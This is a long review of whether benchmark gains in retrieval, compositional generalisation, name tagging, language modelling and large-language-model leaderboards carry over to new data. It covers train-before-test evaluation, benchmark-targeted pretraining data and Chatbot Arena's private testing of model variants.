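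*Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) objects that several of BEIR's tasks, such as predicting citations, are not really search. A retriever that does badly on those tasks may still work well for search.

### Embedding leaderboards since BEIR

ANCE and TAS-B produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that should be close together for texts with similar meanings. People use embeddings to sort and group texts as well as to search them. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) covers all these uses, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls it the "de facto reference leaderboard" for embedding models. MTEB's first English version has 56 datasets, and *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes a second version with 41.

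A broad benchmark makes it harder to succeed by fitting a single dataset, but developers can still train for all of its datasets. According to *Causal2Vec* (2025), many companies' embedding models, including Qwen3 Embedding, owe their strong results to large amounts of private or machine-written training data for various embedding tasks. The paper therefore compares its method only with models trained on public search data. Without that restriction, a gain could come from the method or from training data that resembles the test.

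*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) reports models' scores on altered versions of MTEB's tasks. On the original Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' questions by topic, four of the models scored almost the same, from 90.9 to 92.4. On the altered version, they ranged from 79.6 to 87.6, and the model that had been last came second. On 20Newsgroups, which involves grouping online posts by subject, one model led another by 5.1 points on the original but trailed it by 5.8 on the altered version. But all four kept their order on SemRel2024, which involves judging how closely sentences are related. Altering a text can change which answer is right, so some of the lost points may not reflect model errors.

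In October 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, launched the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark (RTEB), which tests only search. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* (2025) says it aims to measure how well models generalise to real searches. Some of its datasets are public, but MTEB's maintainers keep the others private and run the models on them, as Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* explains. As in Kaggle's contests, comparing public and private results could reveal overfitting. However, readers of MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard can't make that comparison for now, because the maintainers have temporarily removed the "Private" column, according to a notice on the leaderboard.

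### Methods made for an artificial task

SCAN is an artificial dataset in which a model translates commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into a sequence of actions. It tests compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model might see "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" in training and then have to carry out "jump twice". Ordinary neural networks often failed, so researchers designed special methods for SCAN, and several reached 100% on multiple tests.

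Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, tried such methods on two datasets of questions written by people. The model must translate GeoQuery's questions about US geography into formal queries, and Spider's questions about many databases into the database language SQL. The researchers trained each method afresh on each dataset and compared it with T5, a general language model that had learned from a large amount of ordinary text.

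They also designed NQG, a method that learns a grammar of translation rules. One of its rules for SCAN is that "X thrice" means doing X three times. A combined system, NQG-T5, uses NQG's answer if the grammar produces one and T5's answer otherwise. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers. In the "longer" tests, the examples are longer than those in the training data.

| Method | SCAN, "turn left" | SCAN, longer | GeoQuery, standard | GeoQuery, longer | Spider, random split |
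|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGPS | 99.7 | 20.3 | 62.1 | 9.3 | |
| Syntactic Attention | 99.9 | 15.2 | 77.5 | 23.6 | |
| NQG | 100 | 100 | 76.8 | 37.4 | 1.3 |
| T5 (base) | 62.0 | 14.4 | 92.9 | 39.1 | 82.0 |
| NQG-T5 (base) | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 52.2 | 81.8 |

CGPS and Syntactic Attention beat T5 by almost 38 points on the "turn left" test, but T5 beats both in every GeoQuery comparison. NQG solves SCAN completely but produces an answer for only 1.5% of the Spider questions, although 87.5% of those answers are right. It answers so few because its rules rely on each phrase of the question corresponding to one piece of the output, which is true of SCAN but often not of SQL.

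The idea behind NQG can also help outside SCAN. The combined system beats T5 by 13 points on GeoQuery's longer questions, but it has no advantage on the standard GeoQuery test and is 0.2 points worse on Spider. It gains only where the grammar fits the data, and it loses little elsewhere because it can fall back on T5.

Two of the methods with perfect SCAN scores are missing from the GeoQuery results. The code for one was specific to SCAN, and the developers of the other had not released theirs. Writing code for a single dataset is an extreme form of specialisation, and a study of correlations can't detect it because such a study can include only methods that run on both datasets.

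*The Validity of Evaluation Results* makes a broader comparison of six methods, using the concurrence measure from the question-answering study. The methods are tested on 18 ways of splitting SCAN, GeoQuery, Spider and another artificial dataset, COGS, into training and test sets. All 18 splits are meant for research on compositional generalisation, though some are ordinary random splits included for comparison. The average Kendall's tau between two splits is 0.22, so about six of the 15 pairs of methods swap order between them. Repeating the same test with different random seeds gives an average tau of 0.76, so noise explains only part of the disagreement.

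Two tests rank models more similarly when both use data written by people. Tau averages 0.54 between tests on the human-written datasets, GeoQuery and Spider, 0.22 between tests on the artificial datasets, and 0.19 when one test uses each kind of data. The average is also slightly higher for tests that share a dataset (0.38) than for tests of the same kind of generalisation (0.32).

One method can consistently rank first even when the rankings on different tests agree little on average. T5 has the highest score on all eight of the GeoQuery and Spider tests and on most of the SCAN tests. The order of the other methods varies much more, and on some SCAN tests it means little because nearly all of them fail. On one SCAN test, five of the six methods score 1.1% or less.

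Some of T5's advantage comes from what it learned about the words in pretraining. When the researchers replaced some of the words with made-up strings, the scores of the pretrained methods fell sharply, while those of the methods trained from scratch did not. This is a flaw in the test as a measure of compositional generalisation, but familiarity with English words is a real advantage in a system meant to answer questions in English, and it carries over to other English datasets.

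### Name taggers and the age of their data

Pretraining also helps to explain why gains on the CoNLL-2003 name-recognition benchmark held up so well. The benchmark's test articles are Reuters news from December 1996. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* compares systems' scores on these articles with their scores on Reuters articles from the same days of December 2020, labelled in the same style. All the systems were trained for the task on the old training set, and none had been trained on any text from the period of the new articles. The table shows each system's change in F1 on the new articles, as a percentage of its old score, and how many places it moved in a ranking of 21.

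| System | Source of its general knowledge of words | Change in F1 | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | Word vectors, text up to 2014 | −20.3% | −7 |
| Flair | Pretrained recurrent network, text up to 2014 | −5.6% | −7 |
| BERT (large) | Pretrained transformer, text up to 2018 | −2.0% | +3 |
| T5 (large) | Pretrained transformer, text from 2019 | −0.6% | +11 |
| RoBERTa (large) | Pretrained transformer, text up to 2019 | +0.6% | +3 |
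| LUKE | Pretrained transformer, text up to 2019 | +1.1% | 0 |

The move from recurrent networks to pretrained transformers therefore improved results more on modern news than on the leaderboard. But the benchmark was a poor predictor of how individual systems would rank on newer text. Flair did well on the old test set but fell seven places on the new one, while the large T5 rose eleven places.

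The newer systems have more parameters, a different architecture and more recent pretraining text than the older ones, so it is hard to say which feature helped most. In most families, larger models lost less. The smallest ALBERT lost 3.6%, for example, and the largest 2.2%. But size can't explain why BERT and RoBERTa models of about the same size also differ. RoBERTa also needed little of the old training data. A base-sized version trained on a tenth of it did slightly better on the 2020 articles than on the 1996 ones.

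As another check for overfitting, the researchers shuffled the original articles into new training, development and test sets and retrained the systems. Nearly all of them scored higher than on the official test set, whereas overfitting to that set should have made them score lower. This is fairly weak evidence, because random splits tend to be easier, as the part-of-speech studies found. Still, it suggests that the losses on the 2020 articles had more to do with the passage of time than with overuse of the old test set.

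### When nobody tunes the baseline

Every gain described so far was real on its own benchmark, but some published gains are not real even there, because the researchers tuned the new method more than the baseline.

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) looked at whether gains carried over in language modelling, the task of predicting the next word of a text. The usual score is perplexity. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. For years the standard method had been the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997. Two newer recurrent designs, the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and NAS, had better reported results on the Penn Treebank. NAS came from an automated search that tried thousands of designs and kept those that did well on this same benchmark.

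Melis and colleagues gave all three models the same number of parameters and tuned them with the same automatic program, which chose settings such as the learning rate and amount of regularisation. Tuning one of the LSTMs took about 1,500 trials. The table gives test perplexities for models with 24 to 28 million parameters. Wikitext-2 is a collection of Wikipedia text about twice the size of the Penn Treebank.

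| Architecture | Penn Treebank, as published | Penn Treebank, equal tuning | Wikitext-2, equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM was last by more than three points in the published results, but first on both datasets when all three models were tuned equally. Tuning improved the LSTM by nearly 11 points and the other two models by three or four, probably because the other models' developers had already tuned them more thoroughly. Melis and colleagues couldn't rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but another group working at the same time got an LSTM of this size down to 57.3.

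Melis and colleagues also show that unequal tuning can distort a comparison on a second dataset. Earlier papers had reused settings chosen for the Penn Treebank on Wikitext-2. When Melis and colleagues did this with a one-layer LSTM, it had a perplexity of 76.3 (lower is better), behind the tuned versions of both newer designs. When they tuned the same LSTM on Wikitext-2, its perplexity was 65.9, and it beat both. If only the newer designs had been tuned, their advantage would have seemed to carry over to new data, when it was entirely due to the tuning.

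Melis and colleagues suggest that the search that produced NAS may also have fitted its design to the Penn Treebank, but say they would need to test deeper versions of NAS to be sure. With equal tuning, NAS trails the LSTM by 1.4 points on the Penn Treebank and by 3.9 on Wikitext-2.

### Transformer modifications in one code base

By 2021 the transformer had replaced the LSTM as the standard architecture, and researchers had proposed many improvements to it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 variants in a single code base at Google. They pretrained each on the same web text, then fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German.

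Most variants brought no meaningful improvement. The table shows a selection of the variants. The loss measures errors in predicting missing text during pretraining, so lower is better. A higher BLEU score means a better translation.

| Variant | Parameters, millions | Pretraining loss | Translation, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 223 | 1.838 | 26.6 |
| SwiGLU (a different function inside each layer) | 223 | 1.789 | 27.0 |
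| RMS normalisation (a simpler way to rescale values) | 223 | 1.821 | 27.1 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 1.758 | 26.8 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 | 1.863 | 26.6 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 2.053 | 23.9 |
| Dynamic convolution | 257 | 2.047 | 17.0 |

The variants that helped were mostly small changes, like SwiGLU, or ones that used more parameters or computation, like the Switch Transformer. Most of the other helpful variants had first been developed in the same code base that Narang and colleagues used for the test, which suggests that a modification's benefit can depend on unreported details of the software around it.

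Narang and colleagues may have made mistakes in rebuilding other people's methods. They contacted the inventors of 12 of them, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct. Many of the methods remain unchecked, though, and a result as bad as dynamic convolution's 17.0 could well come from unsuitable settings.

The hyperparameter settings are the more serious problem. Narang and colleagues used the same settings for nearly all variants, and took them from T5, which is close to the standard transformer. They argue that a really useful improvement shouldn't need special tuning. As a check, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, whose loss after a short training run had been 2.40, against 2.18 for the standard model. Only two of the 25 improved on 2.40, and the best reached 2.27, which closed about three-fifths of the gap.

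Narang and colleagues kept settings fixed, so their results show what someone gains by adding a modification to an existing system and changing nothing else. Melis and colleagues measured how good each method can be once tuned, giving all methods equal tuning. A method can do poorly with fixed settings but well after tuning, as the LSTM did on Wikitext-2.

Later developments support Narang and colleagues on at least two points. SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, which did well in their test, are now standard parts of models such as Llama. Both are also part of the baseline in a follow-up, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The team, at the Chinese company Tencent, tested 19 further modifications in models with 1.2 billion parameters, again with fixed settings, and averaged the scores for each over 12 benchmarks.

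Three training runs of the baseline, done to see how much its score varied by chance, scored within 0.4 points of each other. Six modifications seemed to help, but only two gains were still significant after a correction for making 19 comparisons, 0.9 points for Softpick and 0.7 for HybridNorm. Five modifications were significantly worse than the baseline, by 0.9 to 16 points. HybridNorm then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

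Zhao and colleagues' title is a little too pessimistic about the rest. They also trained seven promising modifications, including Softpick, at the larger size, and all seven beat the baseline. Their average lead grew from about 0.5 points at the smaller size to 1.2 at the larger. The group trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look better than they are. But correcting for 19 comparisons makes small real gains easy to miss, and several of these modifications may have produced one. The ranking of the seven changed almost completely between the two sizes, so the smaller models were of little use for picking the best.

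### Why some gains lasted

These results differ partly because some of the new datasets were more like the original data than others. ANCE and TAS-B beat BM25 by 12 and 13 points on Natural Questions, whose search queries resemble those of MS MARCO. On Touché-2020, where the task is to find arguments about a controversial question, they scored 13 and 21 points below it. The name taggers were tested on articles 24 years newer than the original ones, but these came from the same news agency and had the same kind of labels.

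Pretraining helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a gain will carry over. How a method uses its pretrained knowledge also matters. DeepCT and ColBERT both started from the same version of BERT and trained on MS MARCO, yet on other data DeepCT scored 28% below BM25 and ColBERT scored slightly above it. DeepCT uses BERT only to weight each word, and still can't find a document that shares no words with the query.

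Specialisation is risky mainly when a method has no fallback when its assumptions fail. NQG alone was useless on Spider, but adding it to T5 did almost no harm there and still helped on GeoQuery.

Unequal tuning is a different kind of problem, because the gain is false even on the original benchmark. Melis and colleagues tuned the older LSTM as carefully as the newer RHN on the Penn Treebank, where the RHN's lead had first been reported, and found that the lead disappeared.

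## Large language models that arrive unequally prepared for a benchmark

Every team on the SQuAD leaderboard had the same training questions, as did the 20 methods that Liu and colleagues compared. This is mostly no longer true of large language models. Their benchmarks often consist only of test questions, and testers run each model as its developer released it, which researchers call direct evaluation. Developers choose their own training data and often keep it secret. A model with a higher score may be better in general, or its developer may have trained it more for this kind of test.

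### Training on the test task

Developers can give a model practice for a benchmark without using the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't regard it as cheating, unlike contamination, where the test questions themselves are in the training data. Qwen's developers, for example, trained on the test task by mixing instruction data into their pretraining text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote part of their text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 tried different mixtures of text and used benchmark scores to choose between them.

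To measure the effect, the group compared 56 base models, which have had pretraining but no later training as assistants. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The group divided them at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention these practices from about then. They tested the models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps. Models also improve when developers spend more computation on them, so the group fitted a formula that allows for this:

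accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point where models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

The newer models' lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The group then fine-tuned all 56 models in the same way, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the two generations differed by half a point on each benchmark, which is too small a gap to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved a great deal and the newer ones much less.

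To test whether the newer models had simply memorised MMLU's answers, the group changed how they asked the questions. On MMLU, testers show the model the options and it picks one. On ARC and HellaSwag, they usually don't show the options. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its answer. The table shows the gap between newer and older models at equal computation. The newer models led wherever the gap is above two points, and the smaller gaps are not statistically significant.

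| Benchmark | Gap, options hidden | Gap, options listed | Gap, options listed, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

On all three benchmarks, the newer models outperform older ones only when the answer options are visible. They have become better at multiple-choice tests without necessarily knowing more.

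The maths result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 problems teaches a model maths as well as the style of the test. If newer models led because they had already seen more maths, their lead reflected a real skill, and equal fine-tuning would hide it by teaching older models the same skill. The comparison also holds training computation constant, so it doesn't show that newer models are no better for users. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matches the older Llama 2 with 70 billion. The two took similar amounts of computation to train, but the smaller model needs much less to run.

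Preparation affected which models seemed best. As released, Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 and Pythia models trained with the same amount of compute, and no Pythia model did better than guessing. After equal fine-tuning, scores in all three families followed about the same trend as training compute increased.

### Choosing pretraining text to suit a benchmark

A developer can also prepare a model by choosing which web pages it reads. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested this with a method called BETR, which picks documents that resemble benchmark questions:

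1. Turn over 14,000 benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into embeddings.
2. For each question, rank the documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank it gets from any question.
3. Train a small classifier to recognise the top-scoring tenth, and run it on the remaining billions of documents.
4. Keep the best 10% of the text and pretrain a model on it.

The researchers aimed BETR at ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, and separately at 39 others. They compared both versions with DCLM-Baseline, an existing filter that favours text resembling instruction data and explanations from Reddit. The table gives average scores for models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

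| How the text was chosen | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Like the ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Like the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Compared with the existing filter, targeting the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the others by 2.1. A leaderboard made up of the ten would have shown only the improvement. BETR would also have looked much more efficient, because it reached the same average on the ten as the strongest existing filters with only 35% to 55% of the computation.

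Choosing training text to resemble a single benchmark had a larger effect. In shorter training runs, a model trained on text resembling HellaSwag scored 61.5 on HellaSwag and 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. A model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text but resembling MMLU, scored 50.8 on HellaSwag and 53.0 on MMLU.

Using BETR to select text by its similarity to the benchmarks' training questions gave an average score of 62.3 on the ten benchmarks, and using the test questions gave 62.4. Deleting web text that overlapped with the test questions lowered the score by only 0.2 points. Searching for leaked test questions would therefore miss most of the advantage.

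The damage depends on how few benchmarks are targeted. As the researchers targeted more of the 39 benchmarks, results on the ten they had left out stayed flat up to five targets and then improved steadily. Many developers probably do a weaker version of this unintentionally, because they build a filter, train a model, look at its benchmark scores and adjust the filter.

### Train-before-test

If testers can't find out how well each model was prepared for a benchmark, they can give all the models the same preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, giving every model the same fine-tuning on a benchmark's training data before testing it. They say the resulting scores measure a model's "potential" rather than its performance as released.

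They used 61 models from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi), none with more than 14 billion parameters. Some were base models, and others had already had training to follow instructions. The 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, maths and medicine. For each benchmark and model, the procedure was:

1. Take up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training examples.
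2. Fine-tune the model on them for five passes, separately with three learning rates. To save computation, use a technique that adjusts only a small set of parameters.
3. Keep the version that does best on validation data.
4. Test that version on up to 10,000 test examples.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They ranked the models on each benchmark, both as released (direct evaluation) and after fine-tuning on that benchmark (train-before-test), and calculated Kendall's tau for all 276 pairs of benchmarks. Tau averaged 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 with train-before-test, and rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ordered about 440 of the 1,830 pairs of models differently under direct evaluation and about 220 with train-before-test.

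Natural Questions, in a version where the model must answer without seeing a passage, had agreed least with the other 23 benchmarks. Its average tau with them rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

Under direct evaluation, even benchmarks in the same category often ranked models differently. The next table gives the average tau between benchmarks in each category. The figures for science, maths and medicine each come from a single pair of benchmarks.

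| Category | Direct evaluation | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Common sense | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Question answering | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Science | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Maths | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.62 | 0.80 |

After equal training, benchmarks from different categories agreed almost as well as benchmarks from the same category. Zhang and colleagues examined this agreement with principal component analysis, which finds the single underlying quantity that explains as much of the variation in a table of scores as possible. That quantity explained 70% of the variation between models as released and 86% after equal training. Among the Qwen models alone, the figures were 74% and 93%. Models pretrained with more computation scored higher on this quantity.

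The wide range of model sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, accounts for some of this agreement. But direct evaluation covered the same range and reached only 0.52, so the range can't explain the improvement. Because of the range, though, 0.76 is too optimistic for someone choosing between two models of similar size.

The choice of benchmarks may also have helped train-before-test. Zhang and colleagues started with 37 benchmarks that had enough training data. They dropped seven that require a model to write out its answer, because these took a lot of compute to run and were too hard for small models. They dropped another six where fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance because more than a fifth of the models did not improve, and train-before-test is least likely to work on benchmarks like these six.

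Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that fine-tuned models rank similarly across benchmarks because of differences that existed before fine-tuning, rather than irrelevant differences that fine-tuning introduced. They measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and StackExchange posts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For base models, the ranking by prediction before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average tau of 0.78. For models with instruction training, the average was only 0.51, probably because that training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text while raising its benchmark scores.

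Train-before-test in effect recreates the conditions of Liu and colleagues' study, but compares pretrained models instead of methods. Both test which starting point gives the best result on a new dataset.

### Models nobody can fine-tune, and users who won't

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies don't easily allow customers to fine-tune their models. They contend that "the problem is with the model provider". It is reasonable to demand that providers change this, but that doesn't help anyone who has to compare those models today. They also tested no models with more than 14 billion parameters, so it remains unclear whether the same holds for much larger ones.

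A more basic limit of train-before-test is that many people use a model without training it further. If one model already follows instructions well and another would do so only after training on 50,000 examples, the first is the better choice for them, but train-before-test would hide the difference. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting scores from both before and after training. Train-before-test suits users who plan to adapt a model, such as a hospital that wants to train one on its own records.

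Many benchmarks also have no training set, and substitute training data can distort the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by over 16% depending on the collection.

One proposed method needs only one example with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model is first trained on the single example, which teaches it the form of the task, and then on the test questions without their correct answers. For each test question, it generates several answers, and training rewards those that match the most common one. On MATH500, the choice of example changed the score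 by less than 1%.

Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The models scored nearly the same on both, so they had not just fitted the questions they had trained on.

They then applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned to reason better. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led the original by 27 points on average. After the extra practice, the lead almost vanished. The exceptions were the DeepSeek-R1-Distill versions, which had learned from a much stronger model's written solutions and kept an advantage.

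Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are artefacts of familiarity with the task, which may go too far. Several of the fine-tuned versions were themselves produced by reinforcement learning on maths problems, and the new method gave the original model more training of the same kind. The result shows that the gains are easy to reproduce, which matters a lot for judging a new training recipe. But the fine-tuned model is still more useful than the original to someone who needs maths problems solved. The published scores also came from different papers, so some of the 27 points may reflect differences in testing.

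### How far scores as released predict other scores

Most people still have only direct evaluation to go by, and studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much it is worth.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether scores on four well-known tests of common sense (WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA) help predict how models do on other tasks. They ran 23 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on these tests and on eight tasks that call for common sense in context, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. They then tried to predict how the models of one family would do on each task, using a formula fitted to the other five families. They first used only each model's size and its scores on tests of grammar, maths and science, then added the common-sense scores to see if the predictions improved.

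It helped consistently on only a few tasks, most clearly False Beliefs, which is about characters who are mistaken about something, and TRIP, which is about whether a sequence of physical events is possible. Predictions stayed poor for sarcasm and for CEI, another test of social reasoning. Newer versions of the four benchmarks, which other researchers had cleaned up or reworded, predicted no better than the originals.

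The four original benchmarks ranked models similarly, with an average rank correlation of about 0.92. A researcher who checked a gain on HellaSwag against the other three would have found that it carried over, but could still have been wrong to expect it to carry over to sarcasm.

By contrast, *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) reports that a system's scores on other benchmarks are a good guide to its rank on a new one. The study used the public score table of Epoch AI, a research organisation, to examine 44 systems released since June 2026. Published scores on other benchmarks correctly predicted which of two systems did better 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

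The two results are closer than they look. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, so 83% corresponds to a tau of 0.66. The average tau of 0.52 that Zhang and colleagues found under direct evaluation means that two benchmarks order 76% of pairs the same way. Shan and colleagues could also combine scores from several benchmarks, which evens out the peculiarities of each, whereas tau compares only two benchmarks.

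Gevers and Daelemans also asked what a common-sense score adds once a model's size and general ability are known. Large models usually beat small ones on nearly everything, so a benchmark can order most pairs correctly and still add no information about common sense. Shan and colleagues did not account for size and general ability in this way. In another part of their study, with older systems, a simple formula ordered 74% of pairs correctly without using any scores from the systems it was ranking. It used features such as the developer, the release date, the parameter count and words like "mini" or "pro" in the name.

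Scores can order most pairs of models correctly and still do much worse on closely matched ones. In an invented example, 60% of the pairs are mismatches, such as a flagship model against a small one, and scores order 97% of these correctly. If scores order only 62% of the remaining, closer pairs correctly, the total is still 83%.

Finally, the downstream tasks were small. CEI had only 31 questions, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Some of the failure to predict CEI scores is therefore due to noise in the task, and no benchmark could have predicted them much better.

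### Private testing on a chat leaderboard

Chatbot Arena has no fixed test set to prepare for. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard then assumes that each model *i* has a strength π, and that it beats model *j* with probability

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

It estimates the strengths from all the votes and converts them to points. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

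*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 2 million Chatbot Arena contests to argue that large companies had an unfair advantage. Companies could test unreleased variants under false names and publish a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 such variants shortly before it released Llama 4. The best of many scores tends to be too high, as it does on a fixed test set.

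The size of this gain is disputed. Singh and colleagues report the results of their simulation inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh's group had chosen arbitrarily. By Arena's analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades as new votes come in after the release.

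Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, around 20 points each way, overlap. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, since a company allowed to publish the better of two equal models' scores benefits from this noise. The argument about new votes is stronger, because the effect of luck shrinks as people keep voting.

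However, a real difference between variants lasts. Two release candidates of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena thinks it is good if the leaderboard helps a company find the version people prefer. Whether the gain carries over then depends on how closely the voters resemble the people who will use the model. According to Singh and colleagues, voters skew towards software developers, and 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025.

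Companies whose models appear often on the leaderboard collect more of its questions, which they can use for training. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the leaderboard, and had another language model compare its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

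| Share of training data from the leaderboard | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the leaderboard. Arena objects that ArenaHard is not the leaderboard, since it uses fixed questions and an automatic judge. MMLU is also a poor test of whether the gain carries over, because there is little reason to expect training on conversations to improve scores on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Votes from users of another chat service would have been much more informative.

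Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the organisers are defending their own work. Arena says that any company may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine. But it also announced that if a company has tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score will be provisional until users have cast 2,000 new votes.

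*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes adjusting each score according to its position, to offset the luck of coming first. Using more questions also reduces the expected excess, but halving it takes about four times as many. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) describes a rule under which each company first ranks its own models. If it ranks model A above model B, B's score can't exceed A's, so the company gains nothing from a lucky result for B. But an unlucky result for A also limits B's score, which can give companies a reason to misreport their ranking.

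### Post-training as a game

The rewards for a high rank may explain why developers keep preparing for particular tests. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analysed the contest with game theory. Each developer *i* has a model of quality θᵢ, which the other developers know but the organiser doesn't. The organiser gives every model the same amount of fine-tuning, Δ, which is zero under direct evaluation. Each developer then decides how much extra effort, eᵢ, to spend on this one benchmark. The model's score depends on its quality and on the total preparation, Δ + eᵢ, and the developer ends up with

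reward for the model's rank − cost of the extra effort

The contest often has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could do better by changing its own effort alone. Suppose model A is slightly better than model B, and first place is worth 10 units of effort more than second. If neither developer makes an effort, B's developer can take first place with 1 unit. A's developer then adds a little effort to take it back, and so on, until B's developer would need more than 10 units to win and gives up. A's developer is then making more effort than it needs, so it cuts back, and B's developer can again overtake with little effort.

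Chen and colleagues proved that a stable state exists only if, at every place in the ranking, overtaking the next model up takes at least as much effort as the higher place is worth. In that state, nobody makes any extra effort and the ranking is correct. On this account, the danger is an endless race rather than a stable but wrong ranking. Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that current benchmarks have no stable state, but under their theorem this depends on how close the models are. The race is most likely on benchmarks that are nearly solved or still too hard for every model, because scores bunch together there.

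With train-before-test, a model needs much more extra training to overtake another, because the first few examples of a task help a model much more than later ones. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect on WinoGrande with five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Without any common fine-tuning, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each were enough for one model to overtake the next. After all five models had been fine-tuned for 3,000 steps, it took at least 384,668 extra steps.

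The exact figure deserves little trust because it comes from extending curves fitted to the first 3,000 steps to more than a hundred times that length. The five models also come from one family and differ clearly in size, so their order was already fairly clear. The proof assumes that a better model's advantage doesn't shrink as the target score rises. If a weaker model could catch up by training longer, common fine-tuning might not preserve the correct order.

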